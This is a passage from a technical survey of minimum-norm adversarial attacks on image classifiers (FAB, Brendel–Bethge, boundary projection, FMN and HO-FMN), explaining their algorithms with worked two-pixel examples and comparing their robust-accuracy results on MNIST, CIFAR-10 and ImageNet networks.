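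These steps are deterministic. To search more widely, FAB can restart from a random point half as far from x as the best adversarial example so far. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, so 100 iterations and the final search take 303 queries per start. This count is arguably too low, because step 1 needs a gradient for every class.

### Projecting onto a hyperplane inside the pixel box

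Step 3 has an exact and fast solution. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, showed that for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the problem reduces to finding a single number, and that this takes O(d log d) time for an image with d entries. Suppose the gap g_k is positive and has to fall to zero. Each pixel can move only in the direction that lowers the gap, and only until it reaches 0 or 1. The norm determines how the pixels share the work:

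- Under ℓ2, each pixel moves in proportion to its entry in the gradient, or stops at its limit. The unknown is the factor of proportion.
- Under ℓ1, the pixel with the largest gradient entry moves first, all the way to its limit if necessary, followed by the next largest. The last pixel moves only as far as it has to.
- Under ℓ∞, all pixels move by the same amount or stop at their limits. The unknown is that amount.

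The gap falls as the unknown number grows, at a rate that changes only where a pixel reaches its limit. Sorting those points accounts for the d log d, and one pass through the sorted list finds the answer. This takes much less time than a pass through the network, unless the network is very shallow. If the hyperplane doesn't intersect the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box nearest the hyperplane.

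DeepFool ignores the box when it projects and clips afterwards, which can make the attack fail. In the two-pixel example, with margin 1 + 3δ1 + 4δ2 and the second pixel at 0.1, the exact projection is (−0.2, −0.1) in all three norms. An ℓ1 version of DeepFool would instead compute a step of −0.25 for the second pixel alone, and clipping would reduce this to −0.1, leaving a margin of 0.6. The next step would again be for the second pixel alone, which is already at 0, so the attack would never reach the boundary.

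### The two-pixel example under FAB

Without the box, the exact ℓ2 distance is 0.2. FAB with η = 1.05 and α_max = 0.1 gives:

| Iteration | α | Distance reached | Distance after moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.2100 | 0.1890 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.2010 | 0.1809 |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.2017 | 0.1816 |

In the first iteration z and x coincide, so both projections are the same point at distance 0.2, and the overshoot moves it to 0.21. The network misclassifies that image, and FAB moves back to 0.189. The boundary is then 0.011 away, so the second overshoot is much smaller and ends at 0.2010. Later iterations settle near 0.2017 without improving on this. The final search, which is exact for a linear margin, moves the saved image from 0.2010 to the boundary at 0.2.

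DDN needed 33 iterations to get almost as close, whereas FAB has no starting norm and computes the distance directly. FAB also finds the right direction under the other norms. Its first step is (0, −0.2625) under ℓ1 and (−0.15, −0.15) under ℓ∞, and each step is 5% longer than the optimal perturbation.

### Why rescaling the scores does not affect FAB

FAB visits the same images and returns the same answer if all of a network's scores are multiplied by 100. The ratio of a gap to its gradient does not change, so the hyperplanes in step 1 and the distances in step 2 stay the same. The later steps depend only on positions and distances in image space, except for the final search, which uses a ratio of gaps that is also unchanged. Adding a constant to all the scores has no effect either, because FAB uses only differences between them.

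Croce and Hein tested this on the defence from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which replaces the usual training loss with one that pulls the network's internal features towards a fixed centre for each class. They used the CIFAR-10 network from the earlier example of gradient masking. At an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 90.2%, or 2.5% at best after rescaling the scores. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling.

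Pang and colleagues already knew that cross-entropy was unsuitable for attacking their network, and had reported 31.4% robust accuracy against PGD on their own training loss. FAB showed that the new loss alone provided almost no robustness, without needing rescaling or a choice of step size. In the AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein also broke the network using PGD with the DLR loss, which is likewise unaffected by rescaling. This reduced robust accuracy to 0.49%, or to 0.00% when they targeted each wrong class in turn.

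### FAB's results and where PGD does better

The main comparison covers nine networks, three for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes). Of each three, one had ordinary training, one had adversarial training under ℓ∞, and one had adversarial training under ℓ2. For each network and norm, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy at five perturbation sizes. The table gives averages over the six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and lower values mean a stronger attack. The penalty attack is Carlini–Wagner for ℓ2 and its variant EAD for ℓ1.

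| Norm | FAB, 100 starts | FAB, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | Penalty attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 45.47% | 46.18% | 46.07% | – |
| ℓ2 | 35.57% | 36.41% | 44.94% | 45.09% |
| ℓ1 | 29.46% | 33.26% | 49.51% | 35.79% |

FAB's large lead under ℓ2 and ℓ1 comes mostly from one network, the MNIST model trained for ℓ∞ robustness. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 2, that network's robust accuracy was 64.4% against Carlini–Wagner and 57.8% against PGD, but 15.6% against FAB with one start and 0.2% with 100. Without this network, average robust accuracy under ℓ2 is 39.57% for FAB with 100 starts, 40.85% for Carlini–Wagner and 42.95% for PGD. Under ℓ1, EAD's average is then 32.56%, better than FAB with 10 starts (33.79%) and slightly worse than FAB with 100 (32.06%).

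The mean ℓ2 distances show the same pattern. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, FAB's means are within 0.01 of Carlini–Wagner's. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, where other gradient attacks struggle, FAB's mean is much smaller, at 1.12 compared with 1.76 for Carlini–Wagner.

On Restricted ImageNet, PGD is stronger than FAB under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. It lowers average robust accuracy to 26.91% under ℓ∞, against 27.83% for FAB, and to 31.75% under ℓ2, against 33.24%. PGD is the strongest attack in 13 of 15 cases for ℓ∞ and 14 of 15 for ℓ2, although FAB never trails by more than 3.4 points. Under ℓ1, FAB is stronger, with 38.12% against 40.64% for PGD. Croce and Hein gave PGD an advantage by tuning its step size for each norm, but they also handicapped it by using the cross-entropy loss.

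FAB's worst result is for ℓ∞ attacks on the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.325, the network's robust accuracy was 64.7% under PGD with 100 starts and 81.3% under FAB with 100 starts, so using FAB alone would have overstated robust accuracy by more than 16 points.

Croce and Hein also used this network and norm to test which of FAB's additions to DeepFool matter. Mixing in the projection of the original image made the attack stronger even without the move back. With the move back, removing the mixing made the attack weaker, both with one start and with 100. At a perturbation size of 0.35, robust accuracy was 89.8% under DeepFool, compared with 48.7% under the complete FAB with one start and 23.8% with 100. Every addition helped on this network, but the ablation did not test how much each contributes elsewhere.

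The number of starts matters much more under some norms than others. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, with ℓ2 perturbations of size 1, going from one start to 100 lowered robust accuracy only from 22.2% to 21.4%. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with ℓ1 perturbations of size 4, it lowered robust accuracy from 30.7% to 22.4%. With a single start, the attack was clearly weaker there than EAD, which reduced robust accuracy to 24.1%.

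More starts also take more time. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 1,209 seconds with 10 starts and 12,093 with 100, while a long Carlini–Wagner run took 3,691. PGD with 100 starts took about 6,400 seconds for each perturbation size. Croce and Hein gave PGD 150 iterations and FAB 100 so that, by their count, both made the same number of passes, but FAB with 100 starts still took nearly twice as long as PGD at one size. FAB is therefore faster than PGD with the same number of starts only if the evaluator wants robust accuracy at several sizes.

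### Many classes, and FAB's part in AutoAttack

Finding the nearest hyperplane requires the gradient of every class's score, because even a low-scoring class may have the nearest hyperplane if its gap to the original class's score closes quickly as the image changes. Time and memory therefore grow with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, each iteration computes about 150 million gradient values for each 224 × 224 colour image, or about 600 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format.

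The targeted variant avoids this by fixing one rival class in advance and using only the boundary with that class. It then needs the gradient of only one score difference, however many classes there are. Any misclassification still counts as success, so the target only determines the direction of the search. The natural first target is the class with the second-highest score on the original image, and further runs target the remaining classes in descending order of score.

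AutoAttack, the ensemble from the first section, uses this variant with nine targets and 100 iterations for each. Nine targets cover all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The other three members are Square Attack, a random search that uses scores but no gradients, and two versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. One version maximises cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of DLR. The ensemble counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack works at one perturbation size, so it only checks whether the distance FAB finds is below that size.

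Targeted FAB was stronger than untargeted FAB on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks, usually by less than a point, but its nine runs also took more computation than the five random starts Croce and Hein gave the untargeted version. On MNIST, the untargeted version was nearly always stronger.

Auto-PGD gained more from targeting than FAB did. Untargeted FAB left a lower robust accuracy than untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on 31 of those 32 networks. When both attacks were targeted, FAB was stronger on only five of the 49 non-random defences in the full study, though Auto-PGD's lead was usually less than two percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues trained on DDN examples, for instance, targeted FAB left a robust accuracy of 66.74% at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, compared with 66.44% for the whole ensemble.

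FAB still strengthens the ensemble because it sometimes succeeds on images where the other attacks fail. On one defence by Wang and Zhang, FAB alone left 31.19% robust accuracy and targeted Auto-PGD alone left 33.61%, while the four attacks together left 29.35%.

FAB failed badly on two defences. The first, by Xiao and colleagues, makes the network's output jump abruptly as the input changes, so a linear approximation is of little use. FAB found no adversarial examples within the allowed size, so robust accuracy stayed at 79.28%, the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. On the second, by Chan and colleagues, robust accuracy was 58.13% under FAB and 0.53% under targeted Auto-PGD. The FAB paper's statement that the attack "does not suffer from gradient masking" is therefore too strong. FAB is immune to masking by inflated scores but still needs gradients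 that describe the boundary.

FAB also works poorly on networks with random components because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a slight change in the network's output can restore the correct label. One such network kept 63.07% accuracy under FAB but only 11.69% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

### Brendel–Bethge: starting on the far side

The Brendel–Bethge attack builds on the Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image by proposing random steps and rejecting the bad ones. The Brendel–Bethge attack also follows the boundary towards the original, but it computes each step using the gradient of the margin.

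In their experiments, the starting image was the nearest image in the dataset, in ℓ2 distance, that the network assigned to another class, or to the target class in a targeted attack. Random noise or another attack's output would also do. A binary search of at most 10 steps between this image and the original finds a point on the boundary. From then on, with z as the current image and m as the margin, each iteration looks for the step s that solves

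minimise ‖z + s − x‖ subject to m(z) + ∇m(z)·s = 0, 0 ≤ z + s ≤ 1 in every entry, and ‖s‖₂² ≤ r.

The first condition keeps the new image on the boundary, as far as the linear approximation holds. The last condition is a trust region, which keeps the step within the neighbourhood where the approximation is reliable. It limits the ℓ2 length of the step, whichever norm the attack minimises. The attack has no penalty weight or fixed budget, so r is the main setting to choose.

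Without the trust region, the solution would be the projection of the original image onto the hyperplane, written P(x) in FAB. The two attacks solve nearly the same problem but handle an inaccurate approximation differently. FAB gives P(x) a weight of at most 0.1, while Brendel–Bethge moves towards the best point on the hyperplane as far as r allows.

In the two-pixel example without the box, suppose the binary search has reached the boundary at (−1/3, 0), 0.333 from the original, and each step can be at most 0.1 long. The boundary point nearest the original, (−0.12, −0.16), is 0.267 away along the boundary. Three steps reach it, reducing the distance to the original from 0.333 to 0.260, then 0.211, then 0.2.

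General-purpose solvers could solve this problem at each step, but Brendel and colleagues found them too slow and numerically unstable for images, so they derived a separate algorithm for each of the four norms. They report that solving the problem this way adds little to the running time compared with PGD.

Staying near the boundary may also help the attack avoid uninformative gradients. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable there, where two classes have almost equal scores. They offer this as an explanation for their results and did not test it separately.

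### What Brendel–Bethge achieved

Brendel and colleagues tested six networks on 1,000 images each, with five repetitions and a range of settings for nearly every attack. These were their median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training (Madry) | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence (Kolter and Wong) | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
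| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Madry) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The new attack was the best or tied for best on every network, but on four of the six it improved on the better of its rivals by 0.01 or less. The large gains were on the first two MNIST networks. DDN did worse than Carlini–Wagner on both ImageNet networks, the opposite of what Rony and colleagues had found on Inception-v3.

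On the Madry MNIST network, the smallest perturbation that DDN, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool found for each image had averaged 1.69. FAB's mean of 1.12 and Brendel–Bethge's median of 1.15 come from different samples of images and much longer searches, so they don't show which of the two attacks finds smaller perturbations. Both suggest that the combined result of the three older attacks was about 50% larger than necessary.

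Under ℓ∞, Brendel–Bethge left the ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of 37.0%, compared with 50.2% for the better of two PGD versions. On the CIFAR-10 network, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. Brendel–Bethge's median ℓ1 distance was 1.1 to 5 times smaller than EAD's, depending on the network, and its ℓ0 version changed far fewer pixels than two older sparse attacks. The one clear exception was the targeted ℓ∞ attacks on the logit-pairing network, where PGD left a robust accuracy of 0.6% and Brendel–Bethge left 0.9%.

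The attack is also fast, at least with good settings. Its ℓ2 version came close to its final distance after roughly 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. DDN was at best about as efficient. These figures assume the best setting for each network and each budget, which a user wouldn't know in advance.

A separate test measured how much the attacks depend on tuning and repetition. The baseline took the best result from eight settings and five repetitions, each with 1,000 steps. Using a single setting made Brendel–Bethge's performance 4% worse, and using a single repetition as well made it 15–19% worse, a drop similar to those of PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Brendel–Bethge was much less sensitive to a badly chosen value. Changing its trust-region size r by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened performance by less than 15%, whereas changing Carlini–Wagner's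 learning rate by a factor of 10 worsened it by almost 50%. A user can therefore keep one trust-region size for different networks, but repeating the attack from several starting points still helps.

### Boundary projection: the same idea with 20 gradients

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced boundary projection, an ℓ2 attack designed to use very few gradient computations. The attack first takes gradient steps of increasing length until the network misclassifies the image. After that, whenever the current image is misclassified, the attack moves at right angles to the gradient of the loss, towards a shorter perturbation, so that the loss stays roughly constant. If the image is classified correctly again, the attack steps along the gradient to a slightly longer perturbation. The changes in length become smaller towards the end of the run. The attack also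 rounds pixels to 8-bit levels at every iteration and adjusts its steps to allow for the rounding. On ImageNet with 100 gradient computations, the mean distance was 0.28 with this method and 1.43 when the attack rounded only at the end.

With 20 gradients on ImageNet, boundary projection reached a mean distance of 0.35, better than the 0.43 DDN reached with 100. With 20 gradients, DDN reached only 1.18, but Zhang and colleagues left its starting norm at 1, and 20 iterations cannot bring the norm from there to below about 0.40. On MNIST with 100 gradients, boundary projection reached 1.37 and DDN reached 1.41. On CIFAR-10 with 100 gradients, DDN reached 0.21 and succeeded on every image, while boundary projection reached 0.30 and failed on 3%.

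## FMN (2021): extending the adaptive norm to ℓ1 and ℓ∞

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN; Pintor et al., 2021) keeps DDN's adaptive norm but works under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Unlike Brendel–Bethge, which covers the same norms, FMN can start from the original image and needs no separate solver for each norm. It takes an ordinary gradient step, then projects the perturbation onto a ball whose radius it keeps adjusting, so changing the norm mostly requires changing the projection.

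### Projecting instead of rescaling

DDN rescales the perturbation to a length of exactly ε, which never changes its direction. FMN requires only that the norm be at most ε, so it leaves a smaller perturbation unchanged and projects a larger one onto the ball of radius ε, as PGD does. Under ℓ2, this projection is the same as DDN's rescaling. Under ℓ∞, it clips each entry to [−ε, ε]. Under ℓ1, it reduces the absolute value of every entry by λ, or to zero if it is smaller than λ, where λ is chosen so that the resulting absolute values sum to ε.

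The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ projections do change the direction. The ℓ1 projection subtracts λ, which removes a larger share of a small entry than of a large one, so repeated projections concentrate the perturbation on the pixels with the steepest gradients. The ℓ∞ projection cuts back the largest entries, which spreads the perturbation more evenly because the smaller entries can grow to match them over the following steps. The minimal ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations in the two-pixel example have the same shapes.

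The value of λ depends on which entries end up at zero. In *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds λ in expected time proportional to the number of entries.

### One iteration

FMN starts with δ = 0. It uses the margin as its loss, and one iteration of the untargeted version goes as follows.

1. Run x + δ through the network and compute the margin m and its gradient.
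2. Update the size limit ε. If the attack has not yet found any misclassified image, set ε = ‖δ‖ + m ÷ (dual norm of the gradient). If it has found one but the network classifies the current image correctly, multiply ε by 1 + γ. If the network misclassifies the current image, save δ if it is the smallest success so far, and set ε to the smaller of (1 − γ)ε and the norm of the best perturbation found.
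3. Rescale the gradient to an ℓ2 length of α, the step size, and subtract it from δ.
4. Project δ onto the ball of radius ε, then clip every pixel of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.

Like DDN, this takes one forward and one backward pass. Like FAB, it is unaffected by the scale of the network's scores.

Until the first success, ε is an estimate of the distance to the boundary. Where the gradient is informative, the first estimate is roughly the right size, which saves the dozens of steps DDN can spend reaching that size from its fixed starting norm. If the gradient is nearly zero, the estimate becomes very large, which amounts to starting without a limit. Starting this way does little harm. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) replaced the estimate with an infinite starting ε. In preliminary experiments, the estimate saved queries early in the run but hardly changed the final result.

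After the first success, ε grows and shrinks much as DDN's norm does, except that γ decays. It starts at 0.05 and follows a cosine curve, so at step k of K it is about

γ_k = ½ · 0.05 · (1 + cos(πk/K)).

With a constant γ, the search would keep jumping between two values of ε about 5% apart. Three quarters of the way through an FMN run, γ has fallen to 0.007 and the two values are less than 1% apart. The decay also limits how much ε can change. Over 100 steps, a constant γ could shrink ε by a factor of 169, but a decaying γ only by a factor of about 13. FMN therefore depends more than DDN on getting close to the boundary early. The step size α decays along the same kind of curve.

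The cap in line 2 prevents FMN from repeating work. Suppose the best perturbation so far has norm 0.250, and a run of failures has pushed ε up to 0.290 before the network misclassifies the perturbed image again. Shrinking ε by 5% would only lower it to 0.2755, and the attack would take more steps at norms that cannot improve on 0.250. The cap sets ε to 0.250 instead.

FMN can also start from an image that the network already misclassifies, after a binary search has moved it closer to x. The attack then has an adversarial example from the beginning and never relies on the distance estimate.

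### The two-pixel example under ℓ1

With the margin 1 + 3δ1 + 4δ2, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation is (0, −0.25). FMN's first distance estimate is the initial margin, 1, divided by the largest gradient entry, 4, which gives the exact distance, 0.25. A gradient step of length 1 then leads to (−0.6, −0.8), and the projection subtracts 0.575 from each entry's absolute value. The table continues the run with α fixed at 1 and γ at 0.05, close to the values they would have in the first few steps of a long run.

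| Iteration | Limit ε | Perturbation after projection | Margin | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | (−0.025, −0.225) | 0.025 | no |
| 2 | 0.25625 | (0, −0.25625) | −0.025 | yes |
| 3 | 0.2434 | (0, −0.2434) | 0.026 | no |
| 4 | 0.2556 | (0, −0.2556) | −0.022 | yes |
| 5 | 0.2428 | (0, −0.2428) | 0.029 | no |
| 6 | 0.2550 | (0, −0.2550) | −0.020 | yes |

After one iteration the perturbation has the right size but the wrong direction, since a tenth of the change is on the less sensitive pixel. The second estimate adds 0.025/4 to the limit. The second gradient step widens the difference between the two entries, and the projection then sets the first entry to zero. The resulting perturbation is 2.5% larger than the minimum, and the attack now only has to adjust its size.

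The step size determines how quickly the change moves to the second pixel. A step of length α widens the difference between the two entries by 0.2α, so the move takes two steps with α = 1 and about 13 with α = 0.1. A run that starts with very small steps could therefore reach the boundary soon and still return an ℓ1 perturbation spread over too many pixels.

Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the first iteration lands exactly on the boundary, at (−0.12, −0.16) and (−1/7, −1/7) respectively. The margin there is zero, so the next estimate adds nothing. In exact arithmetic, the attack would stay on the boundary without crossing it, but the curvature of a real network makes this unlikely.

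### Pixels that run out of room

FMN projects onto the ball and then clips to the pixel range, which does not always give the nearest perturbation that satisfies both conditions. With the second pixel at 0.1, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation is (−0.2, −0.1). FMN's first projection gives (−0.025, −0.225) as before, and clipping reduces this to (−0.025, −0.1), removing half of the permitted change. From the second iteration on, the projection assigns all of the permitted change to the second pixel, and clipping removes most of it. The first pixel starts to move only once α has fallen below 0.75, a third of the way through the run.

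Projecting onto both sets at once avoids the waste. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses such a projection for FMN and two other attacks. The projection subtracts λ from every entry and clips to the pixel's limits, with λ chosen by bisection so that the total after clipping meets the ℓ1 limit. In the example, the first iteration then gives (−0.15, −0.1), and after three iterations the total change is 0.297 of the 0.3 needed. The attack still approaches the boundary slowly, because the distance estimate assumes that the more sensitive pixel can move. Starting from a misclassified image also solves this problem, because FMN then enlarges ε by a fixed percentage after each failure.

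Shirian and colleagues built the projection for a different purpose, to test whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes to single pixels. They capped the change to any one entry (a colour channel of a pixel) and kept the total ℓ1 budget the same. On six undefended CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, FMN kept at least 95% of its success rate under caps between 2/255 and 16/255. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 8/255 reduced the median largest change by 84%, while the success rate fell only from 89.7% to 88.8%.

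A cap must raise the minimal distance in a linear model. In the two-pixel example without the box, limiting each change to 0.15 raises it from 0.25 to 0.283. The ResNet-50 result shows that the fixed budget of 20 was large enough to cover any such increase on most images. It does not show that the minimal ℓ1 distances stayed the same, which Shirian and colleagues did not set out to measure.

In their control experiment, clipping the finished perturbation instead of enforcing the cap at every step lowered success by up to 88 percentage points. This result is relevant to anyone who adds a constraint to a minimum-norm attack. In the two-pixel example, clipping (0, −0.25) to (0, −0.15) leaves a margin of 0.4, whereas an attack that enforces the cap at every step can shift the missing change to the first pixel.

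### Tuning per image and per dataset

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with earlier attacks on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, allowing each attack 1,000 queries. They found that FMN produced smaller perturbations, converged faster and took less time to run than the existing ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and roughly matched the best ℓ2 attacks.

FMN's advantage is least reliable on MNIST networks. Under ℓ2, DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN on a network trained with interval bound propagation, which trains for provable robustness. Under ℓ∞, Brendel–Bethge did better than FMN on two of the MNIST networks.

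Any such ranking depends on how the attacks are tuned, and Pintor and colleagues tuned them in two ways. When tuning per image, they ran an attack on each image with several settings or starting points and kept the smallest perturbation. When tuning per dataset, they ran the attack on all the images with the single setting that worked best overall.

Tuning an attack per image can give a smaller average distance than tuning it per dataset. Suppose an attack finds distances of 1 and 2 on two images with setting A, and 2 and 1 with setting B. Its average distance is 1 when tuned per image, but 1.5 with either setting when tuned per dataset. Per-image tuning is more useful when the aim is to get as close as possible to the true minimum, because it shows the best an attack can find. But it turns each attack into a small ensemble of its own variants, and the number of queries grows with the number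 of settings tried. A budget of 1,000 queries per run therefore understates the total number used.

Per-dataset tuning is closer to ordinary use, but it puts attacks at a disadvantage if their best setting or starting point varies between images. This affects Brendel–Bethge, which benefits from repeated runs with different starting points. FMN can start from the original image, so it doesn't need to search for a good starting point, although its step size still matters.

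### HO-FMN: searching for the loss, the optimiser and the step schedule

FMN had more difficulty with ℓ∞ than with the other norms it covers. One likely reason is that line 3 scales the gradient to a fixed ℓ2 length, whichever norm the attack minimises. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so a step of ℓ2 length 1 changes a typical entry by about 0.018, or 4.6/255. Entries with small gradients change much less, so they take many steps to reach the ℓ∞ limit, and a minimal ℓ∞ perturbation needs nearly all entries at that limit.

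In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), a group that included some of FMN's inventors, tuned the parts of the gradient step for each network. They left the rule for ε unchanged and varied the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and the schedule by which the step size falls. They tested combinations on 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of nine robust networks, using a search procedure that proposes settings and stops unpromising runs early.

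At an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, the choice of loss mattered far more than anything else. Every combination that used the margin left an average robust accuracy between 64% and 68% across the nine networks. With cross-entropy the range was 83% to 96%, and several combinations found no adversarial example within that size for some networks. The best combination used the margin, the optimiser Adam and a schedule that lowers the step size when progress stalls. It averaged 64%, the same as AutoAttack's published results for these networks, but those results come from a different set of images, and on individual networks the two differed by up to 7 percentage points in either direction.

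Mura and colleagues' 2025 version, HO-FMN (for "hyperparameter optimisation"), is more systematic but still covers only ℓ∞. It replaces the normalised gradient with the gradient's sign, so every entry moves by the same amount. It searches 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule. The losses are cross-entropy, the margin and DLR. The optimisers are gradient descent with momentum, which can use either of two schedules, and Adam and its variant AdaMax, which run without one.

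Each combination has its own numerical settings, such as the initial step size and the momentum. HO-FMN tunes them as follows.

1. Run FMN with eight settings spread evenly over the permitted ranges, and record the median perturbation size for each.
2. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts the median for any setting and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose the next setting where the model expects the largest improvement, taking the uncertainty into account, and run FMN with it.
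4. Add the result to the data and go back to line 2, until 32 runs are complete.

This is Bayesian optimisation, a common method when each trial is slow. Mura and colleagues then ranked the 12 combinations by their best median and attacked 1,000 new images with the top three.

#### What the search found

They tuned the attack for nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, all trained for ℓ∞ robustness. On every CIFAR-10 network, the best combination used the DLR loss. Gradient descent with cosine decay and DLR ranked first on six of the nine and in the top three on the rest. This combination differs from the original FMN only in its loss and tuned settings. On two of the three ImageNet networks, the margin loss gave the best result, so the paper's statement that DLR is consistently better holds only for CIFAR-10.

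Mura and colleagues attribute DLR's success to its insensitivity to the scale of the scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because taking the gradient's sign already removes any effect of scale on the step. DLR also changes the direction of the step, because its denominator varies with the image. At the boundary, where the margin is zero, both losses give the same direction, so any advantage must come from steps taken at some distance from the boundary.

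Cross-entropy produced very poor results in 2023, but two years later it appeared among the top three combinations for two CIFAR-10 networks, with medians only 0.4% and 1.4% above the best. The earlier results were probably due to how the 2023 version processed gradients and set step sizes.

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the first and third combinations never exceeded 2.7%. Each run attacked only 128 images, so part of this gap may be due to chance. The choice of combination mattered more on ImageNet, where the third combination's median was 4% to 26% above the best median.

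The ranges that Mura and colleagues allowed may also have been too narrow, because some of the best values were at their edges. Of the 27 leading CIFAR-10 combinations, five ended with the smallest permitted step size, 8/255. On one ImageNet network, the best combination had the largest permitted step size, momentum and dampening (a setting that weakens each new gradient's contribution to the momentum).

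Finally, they compared HO-FMN with the better of Auto-PGD's cross-entropy and DLR versions. HO-FMN reduced robust accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and on all three ImageNet networks at 4/255. The comparison somewhat favours HO-FMN, because they tuned it for each network but ran Auto-PGD once, without restarts. They left out the complete AutoAttack ensemble, arguing that comparing four attacks with one would be unfair.

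#### What the search costs

A tuning run with 32 trials took 263 seconds on one graphics card. The 32 attacks alone would have taken 239 seconds, so the statistical model added about 10%. Mura and colleagues call this overhead acceptable, but the attacks themselves take most of the time. The table compares their running time with that of a single evaluation of 1,000 images. Each attack runs for 200 steps, and the times in the first and third rows are extrapolated from the measured ones.

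| Task | Images attacked | Gradient computations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation, no tuning | 1,000 | 200,000 | about 1 minute |
| Tuning one combination | 4,096 | 819,200 | 4.4 minutes |
| Tuning all 12 combinations | 49,152 | 9.8 million | about 53 minutes |

Searching all 12 combinations therefore takes about 49 times as much computation as the evaluation it is meant to improve. Spread over 1,000 test images, the search takes about 9,800 gradients per image, the order of magnitude that the fast attacks were supposed to avoid. Tuning only gradient descent with cosine decay and DLR reduces this to about 820. An evaluator would lose little on CIFAR-10 by tuning only that combination, because the leading combinations were so close there.

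Mura and colleagues also timed HO-FMN against minimum-norm versions of Auto-PGD, which ran the attack five times for each image in a binary search over the perturbation size. Excluding tuning, HO-FMN took about 5 seconds and each Auto-PGD version about 20. Saving 15 seconds per run, HO-FMN would need about 18 runs of that size to recover the 263 seconds that tuning took for a single combination. Tuning is worthwhile when the evaluator wants the tightest result for one network or will attack the same network many times, and much less so when the evaluator is comparing dozens of networks once each.

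### Default settings in 2026, and a new attack that borrows FMN's size rule

The same computation can instead be used to run several attacks at their default settings. Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FMN and HO-FMN, did this in 2026 with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks. They used a greedy procedure that repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack, restart or targeted run most improved the combined result per query on 17 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. By their count, 1,000 queries allow 500 steps.

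FMN's share of the queries varied greatly with the norm. In the 12,000-query ℓ∞ ensemble, it received one run of 1,000 queries, the maximum for a single run. Under ℓ1 it received only 300 queries in total, split into very short runs, and under ℓ2 it received none. The short ℓ1 runs suggest that FMN finds some good perturbations quickly and that other attacks gain more from further steps. The zero share under ℓ2 means that FMN added too little to what the other attacks had already found, not that it is a weak ℓ2 attack on its own. The ℓ∞ result is more surprising because ℓ∞ was FMN's most difficult norm in 2021, and it suggests that even an untuned run finds some perturbations that the other attacks miss.

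Of the 12,000 ℓ1 queries, 9,000 went to a new attack that Scionis and colleagues call APGD_min. Its rule for setting the perturbation size comes from FMN. It sets the first radius from the margin and the dual norm of the gradient. After each success it shrinks the radius towards the smallest norm found so far, and after each failure it expands the radius, at a rate that follows a cosine curve. The gradient steps come from Auto-PGD, which halves its step size and returns to the best point when progress stalls. APGD_min also scales the step size with the radius, whereas FMN's steps follow a fixed schedule however small the perturbation has become. Under ℓ1, it changes only selected entries at each step and projects onto the ball and the pixel range together, which avoids the loss from clipping in the two-pixel example.

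## ALMA (2020–2021): an augmented Lagrangian for many distances

Rony and colleagues released a preprint on ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, in November 2020, three months before Pintor and colleagues released the FMN preprint. ALMA returns to Carlini–Wagner's approach of adding the misclassification constraint to the objective as a penalty and minimising the sum by gradient descent. Unlike Carlini–Wagner, it adjusts the penalty weight during the run, so it needs one run per image instead of one for each candidate weight.

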